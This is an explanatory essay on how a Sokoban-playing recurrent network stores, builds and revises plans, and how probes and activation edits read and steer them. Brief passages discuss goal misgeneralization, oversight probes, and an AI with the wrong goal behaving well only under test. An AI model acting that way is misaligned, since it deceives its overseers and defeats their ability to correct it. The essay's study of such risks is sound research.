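# Using mechanistic understanding of agent planning to diagnose and control goal-directed behaviour

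## What would it mean to know how an agent plans?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and acts on it. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that books a flight by issuing a series of commands. Each follows a policy, the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, a large calculation whose details are set by training. Developers design the training but do not write the rule themselves, and they usually cannot say what it is.

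Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out after training, by studying the computations inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts people as understanding how a network makes decisions when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. This is a demanding standard for planning. Someone who knew how an agent plans could point to where it holds the moves it is going to make, explain how they got there, and change them with a predictable result.

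### Agents with and without a model of the world

Many agents are trained with reinforcement learning. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. The designers choose what earns reward, and training has to find a policy that obtains it.

Some of these agents are model-based, meaning they have an explicit world model, which predicts what an action would lead to, and a search procedure that uses those predictions before each move. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns its model from experience and then runs Monte Carlo tree search over it to look for the action with the best long-run consequences. Researchers know where to find MuZero's plan because engineers built the search procedure.

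A model-free agent has no such component. Training shapes a network that maps observations to actions. If that network plans, it learned a method of planning that nobody designed, and its plans are encoded in unlabelled numbers inside the network.

### Sokoban, and a network that seems to think ahead

The best-understood agent of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes, so mistakes are often irreversible. For example, pushing a box into a corner makes the level unsolvable unless that corner is a target. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playable area.

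In the version that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used for training, the agent gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for each box it takes off, gains 10 for finishing the level and pays 0.1 for every step. A thirty-step solution, the median length in the training levels, thus earns 11: four for the boxes and ten for finishing, less three for the steps. The penalty rewards haste, and haste is dangerous in a game without undo. (Other researchers have trained similar agents with a penalty of only 0.01, so findings about hurried play may not carry over from one to another.)

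The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced it at DeepMind. In the most studied version, DRC(3,3), an encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, which three layers then process in turn. Each layer is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small set of weights at every square, taking in that square and its eight neighbours. Each layer is also recurrent, meaning that it has a memory that carries over from one moment to the next. This memory consists of 32 channels, each a grid with one value for every square of the board. The stack of three layers runs three times before every move, so nine layers of computation separate an observation from an action. Researchers call each run a tick. A last, smaller network turns the result into a probability for each move and an estimate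 of the reward still to come. The full network has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Nothing in this design simulates or compares moves. Guez and colleagues still suspected that the network had learned to plan, and they tested this without looking inside it, by checking whether it had three properties expected of a planner.

A planner should cope with unfamiliar positions. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels it had not seen before. It was trained on levels with four boxes, and when given seven its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. A planner should also learn from few examples, since it can work out what it has not memorised. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) performed 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while the smaller version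 performed 33.5 points worse.

In the remaining test, Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. With these idle steps, known as thinking steps, the agent solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve.

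The 99% result is less impressive given that a plain convolutional network with no memory reached 92%, and a larger feedforward one reached 96%. The thinking-time result is stronger evidence of planning, because the extra success had to come from further work on the same picture. But that work may not have been planning, since a network that slowly improved its reading of the present board, without ever representing a future move, might also benefit from the extra time.

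### What counts as planning

Guez and colleagues left open whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. It probably shouldn't if we only want the puzzles solved, but we can't read or change the network's plan unless it has one.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning by what happens inside the agent. An agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions in reinforcement learning required an explicit world model, whereas this one requires only that the agent predict consequences somehow. It still excludes an agent that follows a memorised route, because that agent doesn't evaluate plans, and an agent whose internal forecast has no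 effect on its moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues split the idea in two. A plan, for them, is just a sequence of future actions. An agent has a *causally represented plan* if a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can read those actions from the network's present state, and if changing that state changes the actions to match. In symbols, the simple model *m* takes the network's state *z* at time *t* and a later situation *s* at time *k*, and must give roughly the action the agent will take there:

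*a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) for *k* > *t*

The relation must still hold after a researcher alters *z*ₜ. *Search* also requires generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value.

An agent can meet the first of these definitions without the second, for example by sketching one route and fixing it with rules of thumb. Researchers already disagree about whether DRC agents search. Bush and colleagues think the one they trained does. Taufeeque and colleagues, studying a separately trained copy of the same design, are confident that it has a plan but conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search. This matters because a network that searches must score its plans somewhere, and the scoring is the natural place to look for the agent's goal.

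### Why watching the agent is not enough

Suppose a Sokoban agent pushes a box into a corner and loses the level. The puzzle may have been too hard for it, or it may have mistaken the corner for a target. It may also have been pursuing something other than finishing the level, such as the rewards for quickly placing a few boxes. These causes need different repairs, even though they all produce the same move.

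Incapacity is the easiest of these to test for from behaviour alone, though it takes some care. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a language model on the parts of a task, infers from the results what the model is capable of, and then measures how much of that capability it uses on the whole task. Most models don't use all of it, so a poor score on the whole task doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the ability.

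False beliefs are worse because they can stay hidden until conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example. A medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each turns out in the population it learned from, where blood pressure also affects the result. Doctors then use it on patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. The paper describes two internal models of the world that agree on everything observable in the original population but make different predictions for these patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, one predicts average outcomes of 1/5 for the first treatment and 4/5 for the second, while the other predicts 4/5 and 2/5. Two AIs with these models and the same goal would be indistinguishable before the change but prescribe different treatments after it.

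An agent's goals are even harder to pin down. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function *R*, which fixes what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*). An agent with the reward −*R*, and a planner that minimises reward wherever the original maximises it, would have the same policy. So an agent that solves every Sokoban level may want boxes on targets and be good at getting them there, or may want them anywhere else and always choose the worst actions for that goal. The agent's behaviour does not rule out the second explanation, and neither does a general preference for simple explanations, since the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Observers reject it because they assume something about the agent's rationality.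 *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with cases where two different reward functions lead to exactly the same optimal policy, so even knowing that an agent is perfectly rational would not always reveal its reward function.

Despite these results, behaviour can reveal something about an agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour sometimes rules out certain future decisions, and an experimenter who could watch a perfectly rational agent in any environment they chose could in principle identify its goal. But real agents are not perfectly rational, and real tests cover few environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids in which a key opens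 a door that blocks the way to the goal. Then they removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. It may have valued the key or wrongly expected to need it, and its moves are consistent with both explanations. Arghal and colleagues add a more worrying possibility, that a system with the wrong goal might behave well under test because doing so serves that goal.

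### Tools for looking inside

Training fixes a network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The network computes its activations afresh for each input, so a plan for this particular level has to be among them.

The simplest way to look for it is with a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the activations. To predict which way a box will leave a given square, Bush and colleagues take the 32 activations at that square, multiply them by one set of learned weights for each possible answer (up, down, left, right, never), and pick the answer with the highest total. That makes 160 weights, too few for the probe to compute much itself. As a check, they train a second probe on the bare board. If the probe on the activations does much better, the information is present in the network in an easily readable form. Finding out whether the network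 uses that information requires changing something inside it and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting that part's activations to zero or to an average. If performance drops, the network depended on that part. Removing a large part does damage wherever it is, so the drop needs to be compared with the drop from removing a similar amount elsewhere. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) erased the stored contents of 37 channels that they believed carried a Sokoban agent's plan. The agent's solve rate dropped by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels.

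Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations instead of removing them. Researchers pick two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, run the network on one, and paste in activations recorded from the other. If the behaviour changes to match the other input, the pasted activations carry the information that made the network treat the two inputs differently. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies the method to language models reading code, repeats a warning from earlier methodological work that patching gives evidence about one set-up and does not explain a model's whole algorithm.

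A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add or subtract to shift behaviour in a particular way. They often compute it from the difference between activations in two contrasting conditions. Bush and colleagues instead take the direction from their probes. To make the agent plan "up" at a square, they add the probe's weights for "up" to the activations there. If the agent then goes up, the direction has a causal effect on its behaviour. But steering is imprecise. Its effects vary with the layer and the strength, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that it may suppress a symptom without changing the underlying computation.

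### Three uses for the knowledge

The most modest use of this knowledge is diagnosis. When the box is stuck in the corner, researchers could inspect the agent's internals to check whether the network had marked the corner as a target, had to move before it finished planning, or had a complete plan that put the box there. A probe can provide evidence for one of these explanations, but confirming it requires an intervention, such as correcting the supposed mistake and seeing whether the agent now solves the level.

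Editing requires more, because it means changing the agent's plan, or the goal behind it, while leaving the agent's skill intact. Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, motivates much of this research. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) hope that identifying a model's goal directly will let people monitor for this problem and correct it. Such a correction has to work in situations where the editor never tried it, and success on a few levels is weak evidence that it will.

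Another use is oversight, which requires reading what an agent is about to do early enough to stop it. A probe might be useful for this even if nobody knew how the network built its plans, as long as it stayed accurate in new situations and when the agent had reason to behave well only under observation. But researchers have the fewest examples of these conditions to check a probe against. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

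## Where does a Sokoban-playing network keep its plan, and how does it build it?

A network could store its plan for a Sokoban level in at least two forms. One is an ordered list of moves, such as up, left, left, down. Another is a map with an arrow on each square showing which way something will leave it. Bush and colleagues looked for both and found the map.

### Arrows on the board

The researchers had reason to expect the network to store information about each square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it, and each channel of a DRC has one value for every square of the board. They looked for two facts about each square. *Agent approach direction* is whether the agent will step onto the square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will next come. *Box push direction* is whether the agent will push a box off the square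 before the level ends and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level before labelling every square at every step.

Suppose the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square down onto a target. The box's current square and the next square to the right both have the label "right". The corner square has the label "down", and the target has "never", because the box will stay there. Once the agent makes the first push, the label on the box's old square changes to "never", unless another box will leave that square later.

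The main probes had 160 weights each and no access to neighbouring squares, so they could not work out a route themselves. Bush and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the three layers on 3,000 levels and tested each probe on 1,000 others.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right and would be useless. The researchers therefore scored the probes with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of true "left" squares that it finds):

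F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A probe's score for each direction runs from 0, if it never identifies that direction correctly, to 1, if it is perfect. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 across the four directions, and the agent probe between 0.82 and 0.83. The comparison probes, whose only input was the contents of the same square on the board itself, scored 0 for up, down and left. For right, they scored 0.31 for boxes and 0.23 for the agent.

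With a three-by-three patch of squares as input instead of a single square, the box probe on the bare board improved to a score of about 0.4. The box probe on the second layer's activations barely improved, to between 0.93 and 0.94, because the activations at a single square already contained nearly all the relevant information.

To test whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, Bush and colleagues trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, on a whole layer to predict the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These did only a little better than the same probes trained on the bare board. A plan stored as a map would produce this result, because a map shows where the boxes and the agent will go but often doesn't show which of several planned routes the agent will follow first.

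Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of map in their own DRC, which they trained for eight times as long, on pixels instead of symbols. Their probes used activations from all three layers and reached an F1 of 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent on the hardest set of levels. The box probe already predicted the direction of a box's move with over 90% accuracy fifty steps in advance, which is longer than the whole solution to a typical training level.

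These figures leave out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming. To watch it form, Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation, and read the plan after each tick. The arrows increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also saw the chains of arrows leading away from the boxes grow longer. The thinking steps in Guez and colleagues' work probably let their agent build its plan in the same way.

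### From probes to path channels

A probe adds up many activations, so it can show that a layer contains the plan without showing which channels carry it. In the 2024 study, single channels identified the agent's next move about as accurately as probes that combined all of them, a hint that individual channels might carry the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) then inspected all 96 channels of the same network, 32 in each layer, and sorted them by what they seemed to track.

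| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will later leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will later leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent's next move, marked at the agent's own square |
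| Next action, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, copied to every square |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could make out |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. Anyone can see where the boxes are going by looking directly at the box-movement channels, without training a probe. But many channels are offset from the board by about a square, and some signal a planned move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one. The researchers corrected for both.

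People sorting channels by eye may see the patterns they hope to find, so the researchers checked the labels in several ways. In one, they predicted each channel's activations from a list of simple features. When the list included the future moves of the boxes and the agent, the predictions for the box channels had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations. When it included only what was on the board, the correlation fell to 21%.

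They also tested whether the network depends on what these channels store. Before each step, they set the chosen channels to zero, which erased anything carried over from earlier steps, and let the network recompute the values from the picture and the remaining channels. Wiping all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. For the fairer comparison given earlier, they wiped 37 path channels, chosen at random to match the number of other channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, against 10.5% for the other channels. The 10.5% loss suggests that the sorting missed something or that the other channels also hold some useful memory.

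A DRC layer has two kinds of memory, and the plan depends on them very unequally. One is the cell state *c*, which Bush and colleagues probed in their network, and the other is the hidden state *h*, where the path channels are. At each tick the layer computes four grids of numbers called gates (*i*, *j*, *f* and *o*) from the picture, the neighbouring layer and its own previous *h*. It then updates its memory, multiplying square by square (⊙):

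*c* = *f* ⊙ *c*(previous) + *i* ⊙ *j*

*h* = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*)

The plan survives mostly because the network rewrites it at every tick from the previous *h*, using the weights between channels. A standard network of this type uses *c* as its long-term store, but when Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) replaced *c* with its average at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by only about 21%. Doing the same to *h* left the agent unable to solve a single level. The weights between channels are fixed, so researchers can study them directly.

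### One square, two plans

The network has twenty box channels for four directions partly because a square can need more than one arrow. One box may have to go right from a square now, and another may have to go down from the same square twenty steps later.

The network keeps the two moves in different channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover the period from about ten to fifty steps ahead. Seven of the twenty box channels are long-term. The short-term "right" channel is active at the square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel there. It doesn't suppress the long-term "down" channel, which stores the later push. Once the agent has pushed the first box, the short-term "right" channel switches off at that square, and the stored "down" move passes into the short-term "down" channel.

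Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced this handover through the gates. For down, left and right, the long-term value fades after the earlier move is over, but for up it stays in place.

### How a route grows

Each path channel has a known meaning, so the weights between these channels can be interpreted too. A convolutional network stores its weights in small grids called kernels. The kernel from one channel to another determines how the first channel's values on a square and its eight neighbours raise or lower the second channel's value on that square.

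Routes begin with the encoder, which processes the picture. It has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could multiply its layers and the weights that follow into a single nine-by-nine kernel from the picture to each channel. These kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent. For example, the "right" channels receive positive values on a box's square and sometimes on a few squares to its right. Most also receive positive values on a few squares to the left of a target. The picture alone therefore produces short path segments leading away from boxes and into targets.

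Plan extension kernels lengthen the stubs. If "right" is active on a square, the forward kernel activates "right" on the next square to the right, where the box would land, and the backward kernel activates it on the square to the left, where the box would come from. Other extension kernels make turns, for instance by passing activation from "right" on one square to "down" on the next. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

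These kernels encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it in a given direction. A model-based agent would have this knowledge in its world model. The DRC learned this part of the game's dynamics without being trained to predict the results of its moves.

A kernel of this size can carry information only one square at a time, but the network has channels for the same direction in different layers, so a route can grow by several squares in one step. On a 20-by-20 board, routes spread seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

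The neat forward and backward kernels are averages over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) displayed individual kernels, many had the ideal pattern but more did not. They describe most of the others as the same pattern shifted, or with a square or two added. The averages therefore summarise the combined effect of the weights well, but describe individual kernels less accurately.

### Where a route stops

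On their own, the extension kernels would continue a route past the target at one end and behind the box at the other. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values at those squares, which cancel the unwanted extension. Walls also produce negative values, which keep routes from running through them.

Similar subtractions erase each part of the plan as the agent carries it out. After each move, the picture shows the agent, and perhaps a box, in a new position. The encoder's response to that picture has the opposite sign to the plan at the relevant squares, so it deletes the arrow the agent has just followed.

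### From routes to moves

The network derives the agent's moves partly from the box's route. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one of the agent's "down" channels copies a box "down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which fill in the walk from the agent to the box.

The next-action channels then pick out the arrow on the agent's square. A pooling operation copies the result across the whole board in four more channels, one for each direction. The small network at the end of the DRC uses these channels to select the move.

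This completes the account of how the network gets from picture to action, except for one important gap. The path channels don't fully determine the order of the agent's moves. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another, and comes back to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) cannot yet explain how or when the network makes these switches.

### Choosing between two equally good routes

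The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right or by going right and then down. Both routes are equally long and nothing blocks either.

By the second tick of the first step, the encoder has started both routes. "Down" and "right" have similar values on the box's square, and the extension kernels are lengthening each route from both the box and the target. If nothing else happened, the network would end up with two complete plans for one box.

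The network avoids this with a winner-takes-all mechanism. On each square, the short-term box channel for each direction strengthens itself and weakens the channels for the other directions, so a small lead grows. A sigmoid function then maps the totals to values between 0 and 1, and the losing directions end up close to 0.

In this level, the network settles on "down" because the "down" channels strengthen themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do. This preference comes from the weights, not the level. The direction at the box's square is settled by the last tick of the second step. The extension kernels then spread the result along the route, and the plan is stable by the middle of the third step. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as expected if the network uses those weights to choose between them.

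The long-term channels are not part of this contest. If they were, a push planned for now could remove a much later one from the plan.

### Backing out of a dead end

Growing a route in straight lines is quick, but sometimes the route leads nowhere. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) followed one such case on a 20×20 board.

The network was building a route backwards from the target and reached a square where the route could continue straight up or turn left. The route continued up because the kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning. When it met a wall, it turned left and ran into another wall, where the activation became strongly negative.

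The extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones, so the network could abandon a bad route without a separate mechanism. The negative value travelled back along the route, switching off each square in turn, until it weakened the "straight up" option at the original junction. The left turn then became active, and the new route met the one growing out from the box, completing the plan.

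To check this explanation, the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive. The network stopped backtracking and planned a path straight through the wall.

They then repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned move suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a square with a negative value. If the negative value caused the drop, making it positive should prevent it. It did so in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers point out that short-term channels also go negative for other reasons, such as losing a winner-takes-all contest. They expect that filtering out those cases would raise the figure, but they have not done so. The evidence that negative values prune plans is therefore good for the more distant future but weaker for moves the agent is about to make.

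### When the structure appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) also looked for the winner-takes-all pattern in copies of the network saved during training. For each copy they took the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves (*self*) and to the channels for other directions (*cross*), and computed

(*self* − *cross*) / (|*self*| + |*cross*|)

This measure equals +1 when directions strengthen themselves and weaken each other, and −1 when they do the opposite. It started near −1, began to change after about 10 million steps, and reached +1 at about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through the 2 billion steps of training.

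The formula gives +1 whenever the weights have the right signs, however small they are. It therefore shows when the pattern appeared but is a poor measure of its strength, and the weights kept growing for the rest of training. That date applies only to the winner-takes-all connections, because the researchers give no such figure for the extension kernels.

Other evidence suggests that these networks learn to plan early in training. Bush and colleagues examined their own network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Probes read the plan more accurately as training went on, with most of the improvement near the beginning. Over the same period, the agent started to solve more levels when given extra time to think. In Taufeeque and colleagues' (2024) network, most of the benefit from thinking time had appeared by 70 million steps.

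### Whether other networks learn the same method

Networks start training from random weights, so findings about one trained network might not apply to others. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) therefore trained four more from different random starts. Labelling every channel by hand again would have taken a long time, so they wrote a program that labels each channel by how well it predicts future moves. On the original network, the box and agent channels the program identified matched the hand labels fairly well (F1 of 73.7%).

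The five networks were similar. In each, the program found 21 to 31 box channels and six to eight agent channels, including both short-term and long-term kinds. All five had forward and backward extension kernels. Most had the clear winner-takes-all pattern, in which directions strengthen themselves and weaken each other. The backtracking experiments covered only the original network, so it is less certain that the others prune their plans in the same way.

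A ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory between steps, can also represent a plan. Both research groups trained one and could read future box moves from its activations. A ResNet has to build its plan from scratch at every step, so the plan improves from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. In the 24-block version that Bush and colleagues trained, the plan for the boxes was clearest at around the tenth block and the plan for the agent at around the sixteenth, which suggests that the network plans the boxes' routes before the agent's. Neither group has analysed a ResNet weight by weight, and it may build its routes by some other method.

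### Is it search?

The two groups agree that the DRC has a plan and uses it. They disagree about search, specifically whether the network compares several plans before it settles on one.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) saw the network change its plan, but they did not find two plans present at once or any mechanism for comparing plans, so they doubted that the network chooses between plans by comparing their values. When they looked for such a mechanism, a probe on a whole layer explained at least 98% of the variation in the network's estimate of future reward. Probes on single squares did much worse, and their output showed nothing like separate scores for separate plans. A probe given only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well as the whole-layer probe. The network probably makes its estimate by counting the squares the agent is going to visit, since every step reduces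 the reward. If so, it computes the estimate from a plan it already has and does not use the estimate to choose that plan.

They also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm that examines possible positions one at a time, starting with the most promising. If the network worked in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A\* had to examine more positions. They found little sign of this.

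Bush and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by watching plans develop. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that kept the corridor open. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target, and one of the boxes could not reach any other target. The arrows for the other box soon switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues call this parallel bidirectional search, because routes grow from several boxes and targets at the same time and meet in the middle.

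These are selected examples from levels the researchers designed, and a network could revise its plans this way by following rules of thumb. Another experiment is harder to explain without some kind of search. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box onto its target brings an immediate reward but blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. The probes showed that it needed this time because a path was growing backwards from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached the entrance.

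This result may also explain why the comparison with A\* failed. An algorithm that examines positions one at a time takes longer when there are more of them, whereas a network that extends all its routes at once should take longer when the routes are longer, however many there are. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) did find that levels needing more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. The failed comparison is therefore evidence against an algorithm like A\*, but it is little evidence for or against a parallel search.

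By 2025 part of the same team had moved towards Bush and colleagues' view. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) describe the algorithm as bidirectional search, and they supply some of what had been missing a year earlier. In the level with two equally good routes, the channels represent both at once, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. Negative values remove routes that hit a wall. The researchers compare the activations in path channels to a value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the strongest activation wins. They even call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning.

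The weak point is the evaluation, because an experiment in the same paper shows that the activations have little to do with the reward the agent would receive. The researchers gave the network a level with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, and filled in its memory so that each route was two squares short of complete. The agent took the longer route, although every extra step reduces the reward. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it took the shorter.

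The network seems to choose whichever route connects first, or the one with the stronger connection if both connect at the same time. Shorter routes take fewer ticks to build, so they usually connect first, and the network ends up choosing them without measuring their length.

A race of this kind could also explain a result that puzzled Bush and colleagues. When they removed a wall in the middle of a level, opening a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept its old plan. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. A finished route that suppresses competing routes would have that effect, although neither paper tests the connection.

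Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly we define "evaluating". The network develops competing routes, discards those that fail and settles on one that works, which is enough for a loose definition. The stricter definition also requires it to predict how good each plan's outcome would be and choose on that basis, and the experiment with the longer route suggests that it doesn't. I would call it a search for a workable route, with a built-in tendency to find short ones.

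It is hard to read the DRC's goal from how it scores plans, because the closest thing it has to a scoring function is spread across the kernels that start routes at targets, cut them off at walls and select the strongest one.

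## What does the agent do when its plan is edited?

If the arrows in a Sokoban network are its plan, editing them should steer the agent along a different route. Both research groups tested this by editing the arrows in their networks and watching where the agent went.

### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues used their probes as editing tools. To write an answer such as "up" or "never" onto a square, they add the probe's 32 weights for it, *w*, to the square's 32 activations, *g*:

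*g*′ = *g* + *w*

This always raises the probe's total for that answer by the sum of the squared weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave differently. To test whether it does, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way of doing the same job.

In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either of two paths. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. In both types, the agent normally takes the shorter route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each design by rotating and reflecting it, which gave 200 levels per type.

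Each edit added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had gone that way. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random weights of about the same size. The table gives the averages over five trained probes and over five random ones, with the standard deviation across the random ones.

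| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained probes outperform the random ones in every case, and their results vary by at most 2.4 points. The random probes' results vary much more, and in the third layer's Agent-Shortcut test their standard deviation is larger than their average. Five success rates can only be that spread out if at least one random probe sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels. This is probably because the levels offer only two paths, so anything that disrupts the short one may leave the agent with the long one.

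The 98.8% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The Box-Shortcut result in the third layer is better evidence, because the trained edits usually worked there and random edits rarely did. The same test gave a much weaker result in the first layer, where trained edits worked 56.2% of the time and random edits 31.5%.

The researchers also read the plan four steps into some of the edited levels. The arrows now followed the long route, even on squares that nobody had edited. The network had apparently completed the route from the imposed first arrow, as it does with its own plans.

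The researchers multiplied *w* by different strengths. Edits failed if they were too weak to change the plan or so strong that they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Adding more arrows along the long route helped weak edits and harmed strong ones. The researchers also tried leaving out the "never" part. This lowered the success rate in both types of level, but much more when the edit concerned the agent's own path. They suspect that the network plans its own path mainly by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies on this less when planning routes for boxes.

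### Edits that rescue a level

Those edits made the agent perform worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its performance, using 200 levels similar to the corridor levels in which it needed time to think. The agent solves most of them with enough time but none without thinking time, because it then pushes the nearer box onto the target at the entrance and blocks the corridor.

Some edits to the agent's plan added an arrow at the corridor entrance to show the agent walking in, and others added an arrow to the nearer box to show it moving out of the way. With edits like these and no extra time, the agent solved levels that it otherwise always failed.

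This is some of the best evidence that the arrows work as a plan. The edit supplied only a result that the network would have computed a few steps later. The edit ended as soon as the agent had moved the nearer box, and the agent worked out the rest of the level by itself.

The results also depended on the layer. In the second layer, the walking arrow was very effective, but the box arrow did no better than a random edit. In the third layer, the box arrow worked much better than the walking arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts in the second layer or just after it. A walking arrow added in the third layer would come too late for that check, so the network would not detect that its planned push blocks the way.

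### A push of the right size

Adding *w* shifts the network's activations by the same amount at every square, whatever the network already represents there. This was enough on levels designed for the purpose, but Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) needed a method that adjusts the size of the shift to get an effect on the hard set of ordinary Sokoban levels.

Call the activations *h* and the probe's weights for the chosen answer *p*. The probe's total for that answer, known as its logit, is *p*·*h*: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The researchers choose a value α that the logit should reach, and look for the smallest change to *h* that gets it there. Any change at right angles to *p* leaves the logit as it was, so the smallest change lies entirely along *p*:

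*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / |*p*|²) · max(0, α − *p*·*h*)

Suppose there are only two activations, with *p* = (3, 4), *h* = (1, 1) and α = 32. The logit is 3 + 4 = 7, so it has to rise by 25 to reach α. The squared length |*p*|² is 9 + 16 = 25, so the formula adds *p* once and gives *h*′ = (4, 5). The new logit is 12 + 20 = 32.

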